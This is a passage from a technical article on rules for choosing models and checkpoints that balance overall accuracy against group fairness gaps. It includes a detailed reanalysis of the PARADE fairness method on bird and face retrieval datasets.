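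This rule always favors the worst-served group, however small its gain. Suppose a fifth setting scores 0.81 for M and 0.801 for N. The rule would choose it over setting 3, which scores 0.86 for M and 0.80 for N. M would lose 0.05 and N would gain 0.001, which is one case if N has 1,000 validation cases. The engineer can avoid such choices by treating worst-group scores as tied when they differ by no more than the noise, then choosing the tied setting with the highest overall score.

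### Smallest gap above an accuracy floor

With an accuracy floor, the engineer chooses the setting with the smallest gap among those that keep at least a stated percentage of a reference score, $O_{\text{ref}}$. This score usually comes from plain training. If setting 1 is the plainly trained model, a 95% floor is 0.853. Settings 1, 2 and 3 pass, and the choice is setting 3 because it has the smallest gap. A 97% floor is 0.871, which excludes setting 3, so the choice becomes setting 2.

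In *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2023) use a 95% floor to compare their training method, FairDRO, with other fairness methods. They measure balanced accuracy, which is the average accuracy over all combinations of group and class. About 75% of the people in their Adult data have low incomes, so a useless model that predicts a low income for everyone has an ordinary accuracy of 75% and no gap. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, far below any sensible floor. They acknowledge that balanced accuracy may not reveal a loss of accuracy in the majority group.

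Under this rule, accuracy above the floor does not affect the ranking. Jung and colleagues trained models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and compared men with women. Plain training was 85.8% accurate, so the floor was 81.5%. One competing method reached 83.2% with a gap of 1.5 points, while FairDRO reached 88.0% with a gap of 2.6 points. The rule ranks the competing method first because its gap is 1.1 points smaller, even though it is 4.8 points less accurate.

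An accuracy floor doesn't protect the worst-served group either. On Adult, the FairDRO model that Jung and colleagues selected cut the gap from 6.8 to 2.0 points, but its worst-group accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 76.9% for plain training. FairDRO can give a group with high accuracy a negative weight during training, which rewards errors on that group. An engineer who uses an accuracy floor should therefore add a second floor for worst-group accuracy.

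A "5% tolerance" can also mean two things. Jung and colleagues take 95% of the reference score, while Han and colleagues subtract percentage points. The difference between the two results grows as the reference score falls. For the plainly trained face model, which has a Recall@1 of 0.381, taking 95% gives 0.362 and subtracting five points gives 0.331.

### A precision guarantee in image search

Image search can use the same rule with precision in place of accuracy. Karako and Manggala (2018) used 3,249 stock photographs in *Using Image Fairness Representations in Diversity-Based Re-ranking for Recommendations*. Their system finds the images most similar to a query image, then reorders them so that both men and women appear near the top. A weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls the balance. At $\lambda = 1$ only similarity counts, and lower values give gender variety more importance.

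They choose $\lambda$ with an "allowable degradation ratio" $d$, the largest relative loss of precision that the designer will accept. Precision is the share of top results that are relevant. Among the values of $\lambda$ that stay within this limit, they pick the one that brings women's share of the people shown closest to one half.

In a case study of one query with $d = 0.25$, the procedure selected $\lambda = 0.14$. Reordering reduced the number of relevant results from ten out of ten to nine and raised the share of women among the people shown from zero to half. When the system used only a tenth of the labelled images to represent men and women, precision fell to 0.70 by human judgment, a 30% loss that exceeded the limit. A designer who relies on such a guarantee should therefore check it with new queries and human judges. One query with ten results is also too little evidence for setting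 $\lambda$ across a search service.

### "Not significantly worse" as a tolerance

The engineer can accept any loss of accuracy that might be noise, instead of fixing a percentage. In *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) trained ranking models with a loss of the form $L + \alpha\,\Gamma$, where $L$ measures ranking errors and $\Gamma$ measures unfairness. They considered only the values of $\alpha$ at which ranking quality was not significantly worse than at $\alpha = 0$, meaning that the two models' error bars overlapped.

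On a set of 652 queries to an academic search engine, the best of these values reduced unfairness by 39%, averaged over several fairness measures and group definitions. The average reduction over all the accepted values was 27%. An engineer can more safely expect 27%, because the 39% comes from picking the best result after seeing the test scores.

This tolerance depends on the amount of data. Suppose the engineer calculates a standard error for each overall score in the four-setting example, and accepts a setting if its difference from setting 1 is no larger than the two standard errors added together. The choice is then the accepted setting with the smallest gap:

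| Validation cases | Settings accepted | Setting chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

The models are the same in every row, but the rule selects a less fair one when more data are collected. The tolerance also depends on the type of error bar. Konstantinov and Lampert used standard errors for the academic queries but standard deviations over ten training runs for a larger dataset. With ten runs, a standard deviation is about three times the standard error of the mean, so using it makes the tolerance about three times as wide. A fixed tolerance is better when the engineer knows how much accuracy the application can lose, because statistical significance only indicates whether there are enough data to detect a loss.

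### Highest overall score under a gap limit

The engineer can also fix the largest acceptable gap and maximise the overall score. This suits an application where a law or contract sets the limit. Han and colleagues describe a relative version in which fairness must improve on plain training by a given number of points. With fairness defined as $1 - G$, setting 1 scores 0.78. Requiring a five-point improvement limits the gap to 0.17, so the engineer would choose setting 2.

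If the gap limit is too strict, the engineer may have to choose a model that is worse for every group. A limit of 0.05 leaves only setting 4, although settings 2 and 3 both serve each group better. A limit of 0.005 leaves no setting. Where the law allows it, the engineer can replace the gap limit with a minimum worst-group score. A minimum of 0.75 leads to setting 2 and a minimum of 0.80 leads to setting 3, while setting 4 fails both.

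### Weighted sum

The weighted sum $O - \mu G$ makes the trade-off explicit. Earlier sections showed how to ask people about $\mu$ and why a value above the better-served group's share of the cases rewards levelling down.

Some settings never have the highest weighted sum, even though no other setting dominates them. Suppose the engineer adds a setting that scores 0.874 for M and 0.784 for N, giving an overall score of 0.865 and a gap of 0.09. It lies between settings 2 and 3 on the plot, but slightly below the line that joins them, so at every value of $\mu$ one of the original settings has a higher total. With a gap limit of 0.10, however, the new setting is the best choice. An engineer who has a fixed limit should therefore apply it directly rather than search for a value of $\mu$ that has the same effect.

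The right weight also depends on the units of the two terms. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) adds a model's average prediction error to $\alpha$ times the divergence between the scores it gives men and women. Error and divergence have different scales, so $\alpha = 1$ doesn't mean equal importance. The researchers try a grid of values and tune the other hyperparameters separately for each. They also limit the error, so that a model can't become fairer by making predictions unreasonably far from the labels. The limit still allows some extra error, which may be desirable because the labels are biased.

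### Distance to the optimum

Distance to the optimum (DTO) measures how far a setting is from an ideal point on the plot of overall score against fairness. With fairness defined as $1 - G$, and with $O^*$ and $G^*$ as the ideal overall score and gap,

$$\text{DTO} = \sqrt{(O^* - O)^2 + (G - G^*)^2}.$$

Under distance to the optimum (DTO), the engineer chooses the setting closest to the ideal point, which is (1, 1) if the ideal is a perfect score with no gap. DTO needs no explicit weight and favours settings that do fairly well on both axes. Han and colleagues point out that any improvement on one axis without a loss on the other shortens the distance, so the chosen setting always lies on the Pareto frontier for those two axes.

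They note that DTO assumes no preference between performance and fairness. In practice, the scales and the ideal point determine how much each one counts:

| Version of DTO | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal point (1, 1) | 0.242 | 0.164 | 0.158 | 0.261 | 3 |
| Ideal point at the best observed values, (0.898, 0.99) | 0.210 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.159 | 3 |
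| Ideal point (1, 0.98), treating a gap of 0.02 as acceptable | 0.225 | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.261 | 2 |
| Ideal point (1, 1), with half the gap | 0.150 | 0.127 | 0.149 | 0.261 | 2 |

Two groups' mean distance from their average is exactly half the difference between them, so an evaluator who reports the mean distance instead of the difference halves the gap. Two engineers could therefore use the same models and the same ideal point and still choose different settings, because they defined the gap differently.

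DTO has a weight like the $\mu$ in the weighted sum, but it changes from point to point. For a small change that leaves the distance the same,

$$\mu_{\text{DTO}} = \frac{G - G^*}{O^* - O}.$$

With the ideal at (1, 1), this weight is 2.16 at setting 1 and 0.41 at setting 3. At setting 1 it exceeds M's share of 0.9, so levelling down can improve the DTO. If M's score falls from 0.92 to 0.80 and N's stays at 0.70, the distance drops from 0.242 to 0.233, although nobody is better off.

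On a hard retrieval task, the same ideal point can have the opposite effect. The plainly trained face model has a Recall@1 of 0.381 and a gap of 0.080 between its best and worst groups, so $\mu_{\text{DTO}}$ is only 0.13. The model is so far from a perfect score that the gap has little influence. Moving the ideal point to the best observed Recall@1 would give the gap more influence. This agrees with Han and colleagues' proof that moving the ideal point towards perfect performance favours models with better performance.

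If the ideal point uses the best observed values, an unattractive candidate can change the choice. With only settings 1, 2 and 3, the ideal point has an overall score of 0.898 and a gap of 0.06, and setting 3 is closest to it. Adding a very unequal setting that scores 0.98 for M and 0.48 for N raises the ideal point's overall score to 0.930. Setting 2 then becomes closest, at a distance of 0.073 compared with 0.076 for setting 3. Rescaling each axis to run from the worst to the best candidate also makes distances depend on which settings are in the table. The engineer should fix the ideal point and the scales before training.

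Another option is to put the groups' scores on the axes. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) does this to choose a plainly trained baseline, with each subgroup's best observed score as the ideal. Levelling down always increases the distance from this ideal. In the four-setting example, the ideal is 0.92 for M and 0.80 for N. The distances for settings 1 to 4 are 0.100, 0.028, 0.060 and 0.193, so setting 2 is closest.

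The benchmark then checks whether any subgroup does worse under each fairness-trained model than under the baseline. It selects the model with the smallest accuracy gap in some cases and the model closest to the baseline in others, because a model can equalise accuracy by guessing at random. This comparison is useful when the engineer has promised not to make any group worse off. In the example, that promise would rule out every alternative to setting 1, since all of them lower M's score.

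### Equity-scaled scores

Research on medical imaging often divides overall performance by one plus a measure of inequality. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, apply this to systems that write radiology reports, using

$$\text{equity-scaled score} = \frac{O}{1 + G}.$$

They adopt it because a model that performs badly for every group can have a small gap. The score combines performance and the gap in one number without an explicit weight, so it is convenient for ranking many models. *FairMedFM* (2024), a benchmark of medical imaging models, replaces the gap with the standard deviation of the groups' scores. *FairSeg* (2023) acknowledges that the standard-deviation version may differ only marginally from overall performance.

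The choice between these versions affects the four-setting example, as do some details that a report could easily leave out:

| Amount added to 1 in the denominator | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.736 | 0.793 | 0.806 | 0.732 | 3 |
| Standard deviation, dividing by the number of groups | 0.809 | 0.838 | 0.829 | 0.735 | 2 |
| Standard deviation, dividing by one less than the number of groups | 0.7771 | 0.8185 | 0.8192 | 0.7338 | 3 |
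| Gap, with all scores in percentage points | 3.90 | 6.83 | 12.20 | 36.95 | 4 |

When the gap is measured in percentage points, the 1 in the denominator is much smaller than most gaps, so the score is close to performance divided by the gap. Changing the units alone could change an engineer's choice from setting 3 to setting 4.

Equity scaling doesn't reliably prevent levelling down, either. Suppose two equally large groups score 0.90 and 0.80. The overall score is 0.85 and the equity-scaled score is 0.773. If the first group's score falls to 0.80, the equity-scaled score rises to 0.800. Levelling down raises the equity-scaled score whenever $O/(1+G)$ is larger than the better-served group's share of the cases. The weighted sum is usually preferable because the trade-off is visible and the engineer can keep the weight below that share.

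### Looking at the frontier

Some researchers plot the settings and choose a point by eye. The plot can reveal a sharp bend that is hard to see from a formula. In the example, moving from setting 1 to setting 2 lowers the overall score by 0.10 points for each point taken off the gap. The next step lowers it by 0.57 points per point, and the last by 2.3. These rates are the values of $\mu$ at which the setting with the best weighted sum changes, so the plot shows the whole range of trade-offs at once.

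Two people inspecting the same plot may choose different points, and stretching one axis can make a bend look sharper. Inspection works best for setting the number in another rule, using validation data from a trial run, before the final candidates exist.

An engineer who has to deploy a model needs to pick one setting, but researchers who only want to compare training methods can avoid choosing. Han and colleagues propose measuring the area under each method's frontier, which favors methods that do well across the whole range.

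### The hidden choice of checkpoint

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages. Researchers have to choose one checkpoint from each run before comparing the runs, and papers often use a different criterion for this choice than for choosing the setting.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, introduce a method called DRAF for data with many small, overlapping groups. They make three choices in three ways:

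- The weight $\lambda$ on the fairness penalty takes a range of values, which gives a curve of trade-offs.
- For the minimum size a subgroup needs before training must treat it fairly, they take the value with the largest area under the validation frontier.
- Within each run of up to 200 epochs, they keep the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy.

Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy ignores fairness, so it can discard the result the engineer wants. Suppose a run with a strong fairness penalty has an overall score of 0.880 and a gap of 0.15 after 20 epochs, and a score of 0.872 and a gap of 0.07 after 120 epochs. The accuracy rule keeps epoch 20. An engineer with a gap limit of 0.10 would then reject the run, although epoch 120 meets the limit and has a higher overall score than setting 3. Kim and colleagues also apply the accuracy rule to two of the competing methods, which makes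 the comparison more even but could still hide fairer checkpoints for all of them.

Choosing which checkpoint to keep also affects fairness, because checkpoints from the same run can treat groups quite differently. Han and colleagues show this by comparing epochs 5 and 9 of a plainly trained model that predicts people's professions from short biographies. For paralegals, the epoch 5 model is more equal across sex and economic status but recognises fewer people in every group. For DJs, the epoch 5 model is unequal on both characteristics, while the epoch 9 model is reasonably equal on economic status but still unequal on sex.

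Other papers mix criteria in different ways:

- *Balancing the Scales* (2024) uses DTO twice, but measures it from (1, 1) when choosing a checkpoint and from the best observed values when choosing hyperparameters.
- *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) uses DTO for early stopping, then selects each method's best model by reference to the standard model's results.
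- *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) selects its own model by the area that its trade-off curve covers, but selects one competitor by a weighted loss and another by validation loss. It explains that computing the area for the last of these at every epoch would take much more time.

Tuning can involve a similar choice that is easy to miss. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* first tunes the network's size, learning rate and other hyperparameters with $\lambda = 0$, then keeps them fixed while varying $\lambda$. This saves computation and makes the effect of $\lambda$ easier to see, but the fixed values may not suit a strong penalty.

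The most consistent approach is to treat every saved checkpoint as a separate candidate and apply the same rule to all of them. This requires group scores at each checkpoint, and the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the chosen one scored well by chance. Fixing the stopping point in advance takes less work. Jung and colleagues, for example, report the model from the last epoch.

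### An order of work

The engineer should first use the groups' scores to find and remove dominated settings. In the example, this removes setting 4, which a comparison on overall score and gap would keep. When two settings differ by less than the noise, it is safer to keep both.

With many groups, this step removes very few settings, so the selection rule still has to choose among most of them. Suppose two settings are compared on twelve bird colours, and each is equally likely to do better on any colour, independently of the others. The chance that a given setting does better on all twelve is 1 in 4,096.

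Next, the engineer applies the rule written down beforehand, with its numbers, units and definition of the gap. If no remaining setting qualifies, the engineer should go back to whoever set the requirement. In the example, no setting meets a gap limit of 0.05 once setting 4 is removed, so the organisation can meet the limit with these models only by serving both groups worse. It may relax the limit or pay for more training runs. If it accepts setting 4 because it values equality enough to accept worse results for both groups, the written decision should state that better results for both were available.

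Finally, the engineer reports the chosen setting and its neighbours on the frontier, with each group's score and the point where the choice would change. With an accuracy floor, the engineer chooses setting 3 for any floor up to 95.1% of setting 1's overall score, and setting 2 for floors above that, up to 98.9%. A manager can then see that raising the floor from 95% to 96% would increase M's score by 0.04 and reduce N's by 0.02.

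## A worked case: retrieving birds and faces

In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022, Dullerud and colleagues examined how badly deep metric learning serves small groups when the training data are unbalanced. They also tested their own remedy, Partial Attribute Decorrelation (PARADE), which has two trade-off hyperparameters. The study gives scores for individual groups, so readers can repeat its comparisons with a different criterion. On bird photographs and two collections of faces, PARADE had a smaller subgroup gap than plain training but a worse overall score, so an engineer's choice between them would depend on which measure they used.

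### The finDML benchmark

The study's benchmark, finDML (fairness in non-balanced deep metric learning), compares groups on three properties of an embedding: how close together it places images of the same class, how far apart it places different classes, and how evenly it spreads a group's images through the space. It uses Recall@k and NMI to assess the first two properties and $U_{\mathrm{KL}}$ to assess the third. The images are photographs of birds (CUB200), cars (CARS196) and faces (CelebA and LFW).

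In one experiment, Dullerud and colleagues made some bird species rare in the training data and compared the result with balanced training. Overall Recall@1 fell only from 0.786 to 0.780, but the gap between common and rare species rose from less than 0.02 to 0.212, which an engineer watching only the overall score would have missed.

They then froze the embeddings and trained classifiers on them with balanced data. The accuracy gap was 0.325 with a random forest, 0.131 with logistic regression and 0.043 with a support vector machine. With embeddings from balanced training, all three gaps were about 0.01. The choice of classifier therefore strongly affected how much of the bias carried over.

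A later user can sometimes repair a biased embedding, but not reliably. *Injecting fairness into machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022), an MIT News article about the study, describes this bias as impossible to fix later, but the study's appendix contains a partial exception. Domain-independent training, which fits a separate classifier for each group, reduced the accuracy gap for rare species to 0.003 (± 0.030). Overall accuracy was 0.809, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression. The same method failed when the groups were bird colours, where overall accuracy was only 0.490.

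### PARADE's two embeddings

PARADE trains two embeddings at once. The class embedding places birds of the same species close together, and the attribute embedding does the same for birds of the same colour. Both start from a shared network $\psi$ and then pass through separate final layers. The training loss is

$$L_{\text{PARADE}} = L_{\text{targ}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{SA}} - \rho\,c(\phi^{\text{targ}}, \phi^{\text{SA}}).$$

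$L_{\text{targ}}$ is the ordinary loss for the class embedding $\phi^{\text{targ}}$, and $L_{\text{SA}}$ is the corresponding loss for the attribute embedding $\phi^{\text{SA}}$. The term $c$ measures the correlation between the two embeddings as the squared length of their entry-by-entry product. The gradient of $c$ changes sign before it reaches the embeddings, so training lowers the correlation even though the formula subtracts $c$.

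The weight $\alpha$ controls how much training emphasizes learning the attribute embedding. At $\alpha = 0$ that embedding would learn nothing about colour, so separating the class embedding from it would not help remove colour information. The weight $\rho$ controls how strongly training pushes the two apart. Values of $\rho$ run into the hundreds, probably because $c$ is tiny. If both embeddings have length 1 and spread evenly over 128 dimensions, $c$ is 1/128, so $\rho = 500$ scales it to about 4.

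After training, the engineer discards the attribute embedding and uses only the class embedding. The decorrelation is deliberately partial. In Zewe's example of a model that reads mammograms, a clinician would want to keep some information about sex because breast cancer is much more common in women.

In most of the comparisons below, plain training uses margin loss, and PARADE adds its two extra terms to it. Margin loss compares the distance between two images with a boundary that starts at 1.2 and adjusts during training. With a margin of 0.2, it initially penalises pairs from the same class that are more than 1.0 apart and pairs from different classes that are less than 1.4 apart.

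### The search over α and ρ

For the birds, Dullerud and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and $\rho$ from 1 to 3,000, and plotted the overall score, the subgroup gap and the worst-group score for each combination. There was a clear trade-off on $U_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where settings with better overall uniformity had wider gaps and worse results for the worst-served colour. The patterns for Recall@1 and NMI were noisier, and several settings looked like good compromises.

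With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\rho = 500$, Recall@1 was at its best on all three scores and the other two measures showed a reasonable compromise, so the appendix calls this setting optimal for the birds. But its list of training details gives $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 1500$ for the same dataset and method, chosen by a grid search on worst-group performance. An engineer who wants to reproduce the bird results should run both settings.

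Selecting by worst-group performance gave $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\rho = 1000$ on the CelebA faces, and $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 100$ on the LFW faces. The chosen $\rho$ varies fifteenfold across the three datasets.

The test scores below compare PARADE with plain training. As before, the gap for birds is between the better-served and worse-served halves of the colours, and the gap for CelebA is between the lighter and darker halves of the skin tones. The gap for LFW is between the White group and the other three groups. The two worst-group scores for CelebA are estimates, explained later.

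| Images and measure | Training | Overall score | Subgroup gap | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Recall@1 | Plain | 0.786 | 0.176 | 0.620 |
| Birds, Recall@1 | PARADE | 0.785 | 0.172 | 0.589 |
| LFW faces, NMI | Plain | 0.869 | 0.048 | 0.868 |
| LFW faces, NMI | PARADE | 0.865 | 0.041 | 0.858 |
| CelebA faces, Recall@1 | Plain | 0.922 | 0.122 | about 0.55 |
| CelebA faces, Recall@1 | PARADE | 0.885 | 0.085 | about 0.52 |

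PARADE has the lower worst-group score each time, even though its hyperparameters were chosen for the best worst-group performance in the search. One possible reason is that the bird grid started at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\rho = 1$, so the search could select the best PARADE setting but could not select plain training, even if it was better. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* later found that many fairness methods also did not reliably beat well-tuned plain training. A combination of data augmentation techniques did better there, narrowing gaps without a loss of utility.

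The three datasets also differ in how much overall performance falls when PARADE narrows the gap. On CelebA, PARADE lowers overall Recall@1 by 0.037 and narrows the gap by the same amount, so an engineer should choose it only if a point of gap matters at least as much as a point of overall score. On LFW, overall Recall@1 falls by a little over half a point for each point the gap narrows. On the bird dataset, PARADE barely changes either one.

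### Birds: a smaller gap without a gain for the worst-served

PARADE narrowed the gap in average Recall@1 between the six highest-scoring bird colours and the six lowest-scoring by 0.004, but both groups scored lower. The published scores average 0.914 without PARADE and 0.907 with it for the top six colours, and 0.738 and 0.735 for the bottom six. The gap shrank because the top six lost more, which is close to levelling down. Recall@1 fell for eight of the twelve colours, stayed at 1.000 for green and iridescent birds, and rose only for black birds and white birds.

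The result also depends on how the gap is defined. If the engineer subtracts the worst colour's score from the best colour's, the gap is 0.380 for plain training and 0.411 for PARADE, so plain training does better. The variation between training runs (0.041 for plain training and 0.021 for PARADE) is also much larger than the difference of 0.004.

The scores conflict differently on $U_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where lower is better. PARADE improved the overall value from 0.076 to 0.071, although at least ten of the twelve colours got worse. The gap widened from 0.153 to 0.167, and the value for red birds, the worst-served colour, rose from 0.411 to 0.445. The engineer would choose PARADE based on the overall score, but plain training based on the gap or the worst-group score.

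Methods that tie on Recall@1 may also differ further down the results. *Deep Metric Learning with Chance Constraints* (2022) reports that methods with similar Recall@1 can differ more on MAP@R, which accounts for where all the correct images rank. For a user who looks at a whole page of birds, comparing MAP@R would be more informative than comparing Recall@1 scores of 0.785 and 0.786.

### Thirty olive birds

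The worst-group score for birds is the score for olive birds, which make up only 0.51% of the test images in the study by Dullerud and colleagues. *CUB 200 2011*, the report that describes the dataset, counts 11,788 images of 200 species, about half of which are test images. *Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence* (2025) uses a split with 5,794 test images, and an exactly even split has 5,894. With either split, there are about 30 test images of olive birds.

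The published averages fit this count. PARADE's worst-group score of 0.589 is 53 correct answers out of 90, or three training runs on 30 pictures, and plain training's 0.620 is 93 out of 150, or five runs. On average, PARADE found the right species for 17.7 of the 30 pictures and plain training for 18.6, a difference of less than one picture.

For a score of about 0.6 on 30 pictures, the standard error is

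$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{30}} \approx 0.09.$$

A rough 95% interval around PARADE's score runs from 0.41 to 0.77. The study reports a smaller figure, ± 0.038, for how much the score varied between training runs. Every run used the same 30 pictures, so more runs would not show how the model does on other olive birds. Comparing the two models picture by picture would be more precise than comparing two separate intervals, but a difference of one bird is probably too small to show which model is better.

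The same few pictures affect the subgroup gap, because each colour counts equally within its half. One extra correct answer raises the olive score by 0.033 and the average of the worse-served half by 0.0056, which is more than the 0.004 by which PARADE narrowed the gap.

Leaving out the olive birds reverses the worst-group comparison. White birds become the worst-served colour, scoring 0.729 with PARADE and 0.706 with plain training. They make up 13.3% of the test images, or nearly 800, so the difference amounts to about 18 images. An engineer who had decided in advance to exclude colours with fewer than 50 test images would have picked PARADE on worst-group score. But that rule would ignore olive birds, and the next section covers better ways to handle small groups.

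Calling this a difference between colours is also a problem because the olive and green groups each appear to contain only one species. NMI is exactly zero for both groups in every run, even though the models retrieve the right species for every green query. This happens when all the images in a group belong to one species, because the clusters then have no uncertainty about the species to reduce. The olive score therefore seems to reflect one species that is hard to recognise, and is weak evidence about olive birds in general.

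The iridescent birds probably also belong to a single species. Their NMI was 1.000 with PARADE and 0.800 ± 0.447 with plain training, which is what four runs at 1 and one run at 0 would give. Common software returns 1 when all images of a single class share a cluster and 0 if even one is in another cluster. PARADE's NMI gap for birds was wider than plain training's (0.349 against 0.326), but plain training's would have been wider if its fifth run had also scored 1, and a single image may have caused that run's 0.

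### LFW: people with only one photograph

Many people in LFW have only one photograph, and queries with those photographs always fail on Recall@1. This lowers the overall score and can create a gap between groups. Suppose that 20% of group M's photographs and 50% of group N's are of people who appear only once, and that a model finds the right person for 80% of the remaining queries in both groups. Recall@1 is then 0.64 for M and 0.40 for N. The gap of 0.24 comes entirely from the collection, and no change to the model could remove it without making results worse for M.

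NMI, which Dullerud and colleagues prefer for LFW, gives a very different picture of the groups from Recall@1:

| Group | NMI, plain | NMI, PARADE | Recall@1, plain | Recall@1, PARADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.310 | 0.262 |
| Black | 0.882 | 0.858 | 0.331 | 0.289 |
| Indian | 0.951 | 0.948 | 0.325 | 0.238 |
| White | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.390 | 0.338 |

With plain training, White people have the lowest NMI of any group but the highest Recall@1. Dullerud and colleagues note that the low NMI contradicts earlier research. It may be partly due to the metric itself, which tends to be higher for groups with few images per person.

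PARADE lowered every group's score on both measures. The NMI gap narrowed from 0.048 to 0.041 because the other groups' scores fell more, on average, than White people's did. The score for Black people fell the most, by 0.024, and they replaced White people as the worst-served group. The Recall@1 gap widened from 0.068 to 0.075. An engineer who reported only the NMI gap could present this as progress even though no group in the table benefited.

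NMI has its own weakness on LFW because it barely separates good models from bad ones. The study includes a model trained with N-pair loss, which Dullerud and colleagues say did not perform well on faces. Its overall Recall@1 was 0.187, about half that of the plain margin-loss model (0.381), but its NMI was 0.854, only 0.015 below the margin-loss model's. PARADE's drop of 0.004 in overall NMI is therefore larger than it looks. A better fix might be to keep Recall@1 and leave out the queries that have no possible match. The photographs of people who appear only once could stay in the gallery as wrong candidates.

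The choice of classifier can also change the result. Dullerud and colleagues trained classifiers on the LFW embeddings to identify the person. With logistic regression, the accuracy gap was 0.009 for PARADE and 0.012 for plain training, a difference well within the variation between runs. With a random forest, the gaps were 0.049 and 0.038, so plain training was fairer. The random forest was also less accurate with PARADE than with plain training for all four groups. An engineer who knows which classifier will use the embedding should measure the gap with that classifier.

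*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) also uses LFW, to study how much fairness measures differ. It groups people by the first letter of their names and makes no claim about demographic groups, but its results could help readers judge the figures above. If NMI differs by 0.01 between people whose names start with A and those whose names start with B, a reduction of 0.007 in a racial gap is unimpressive.

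### CelebA: a fairer embedding and a less fair classifier

The disagreement is clearest on CelebA, where the differences are too large for variation between runs to explain. PARADE narrowed the Recall@1 gap between lighter and darker skin tones from 0.122 to 0.085, while overall Recall@1 fell from 0.922 to 0.885. Much of the narrowing came from worse results for lighter-skinned people, with Recall@1 falling from 0.858 to 0.738 for the lightest of the six tones and from 0.930 to 0.887 for the next lightest.

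When Dullerud and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on the embeddings, PARADE had lower overall accuracy than plain training (0.692 against 0.831) and a wider subgroup gap (0.131 against 0.082). This does not fit Zewe's account, in which PARADE reduced gaps in the embedding and in later tasks regardless of the dataset.

The darkest tone, which makes up less than 1% of the images, accounts for most of the wider gap. Without it, the classifier's gap is 0.011 for PARADE and 0.018 for plain training. From these figures it is possible to work out how the darkest group did. PARADE's accuracy on the three lighter tones averages 0.667. The average is therefore 0.536 for all three darker tones and 0.656 for the two lighter ones among them, which leaves

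$$3 \times 0.536 - 2 \times 0.656 \approx 0.30$$

for the darkest. The same calculation gives roughly 0.6 for plain training. PARADE seems to have halved accuracy for the worst-served group, a far more serious result than a change in the gap from 0.082 to 0.131 suggests. For Recall@1, the calculation gives the estimates in the earlier table, about 0.52 with PARADE and 0.55 with plain training.

Dullerud and colleagues suggest that the decorrelation stopped PARADE from using skin tone, and that PARADE had too few photographs of the group with the darkest skin to learn what else distinguishes those faces. They propose combining PARADE with oversampling of small groups.

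The group labels may also have played a part. CelebA has no skin tone labels, so Dullerud and colleagues estimated the tone from three small patches of pixels, one on each cheek and one on the nose. They calculated an angle from each patch's brightness $L$ and yellowness $b$:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L - 50}{b}\right) \times \frac{180^\circ}{\pi}.$$

An angle of 40° to 50° means "very light" and anything below 10° means "extremely dark". With $b = 20$, a face with a brightness of 70 has an angle of 45°. If a dimmer photograph of the same face has a brightness of 53, the angle is 8.5°, and the person moves from the second-lightest group to the darkest. Dullerud and colleagues warn that extreme lighting can cause such errors. The darkest group may therefore include some badly lit photographs, which are hard to recognise whatever the person's skin tone, so part of the gap may come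 from lighting.

PARADE's effect on utility and fairness also depends on the loss it builds on, even within one dataset. With ArcFace, a loss designed for face recognition, PARADE raised overall Recall@1 on CelebA from 0.888 to 0.897 and slightly widened the gap, from 0.128 to 0.135. With margin loss, it had lowered overall Recall@1 and narrowed the gap.

### Later work on fairness in embeddings

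Later research also suggests that treating groups equally in the embedding space doesn't guarantee equal results. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) tested fair PCA, a projection meant to remove group information, on models that search images with text queries. With fair PCA, the similarity between images and queries showed no statistically significant difference between groups, but the search results were still not always the fairest. Methods based on mutual information reduced dependence on gender but also lowered performance somewhat.

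Adding a gender or race to the text query worked very well in the same study. The researchers point out that the groups in most of their datasets were roughly balanced, which made this easier. This method leaves the embedding unchanged, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to reuse the embedding for another task.

Removing group information may not be the right aim. *Deep Metric Learning for the Hemodynamics Inference with Electrocardiogram Signals* (2023) used embeddings of heart signals to estimate a blood pressure in the lungs. Supervised metric learning gave smaller performance gaps between demographic groups than self-supervised contrastive methods did. The researchers attribute this to the embeddings having captured physiological differences related to those groups. PARADE would partly remove that kind of information, and in the CelebA experiment it may likewise have removed something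 the classifier needed.

Another approach compares classes, so it needs no sensitive attribute. *Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss for Open-World Deep Metric Learning* (2024), from Amazon, measures the difference between the best-performing 10% of classes and the worst-performing 10% when a system applies one distance threshold to all of them. High accuracy did not guarantee consistency across classes. An added loss term reduced the inconsistency by up to 77.3% while Recall@1 rose by 1.05%. This comparison would suit the bird data, where at least two of the twelve colours seem to be single species. For faces, an engineer would still need group labels to tell whether the people in the worst 10% come mainly from one group.

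## What comparisons of selection rules have found

Researchers who compare selection rules usually keep the trained models fixed and change only the rule, so any difference in the result comes from the rule. Most of these studies date from 2021 to 2023, and nearly all concern classification. They find that the rule matters, but their estimates of its effect on worst-group accuracy range from a few tenths of a percentage point to more than twenty points.

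### The rule can decide which method wins

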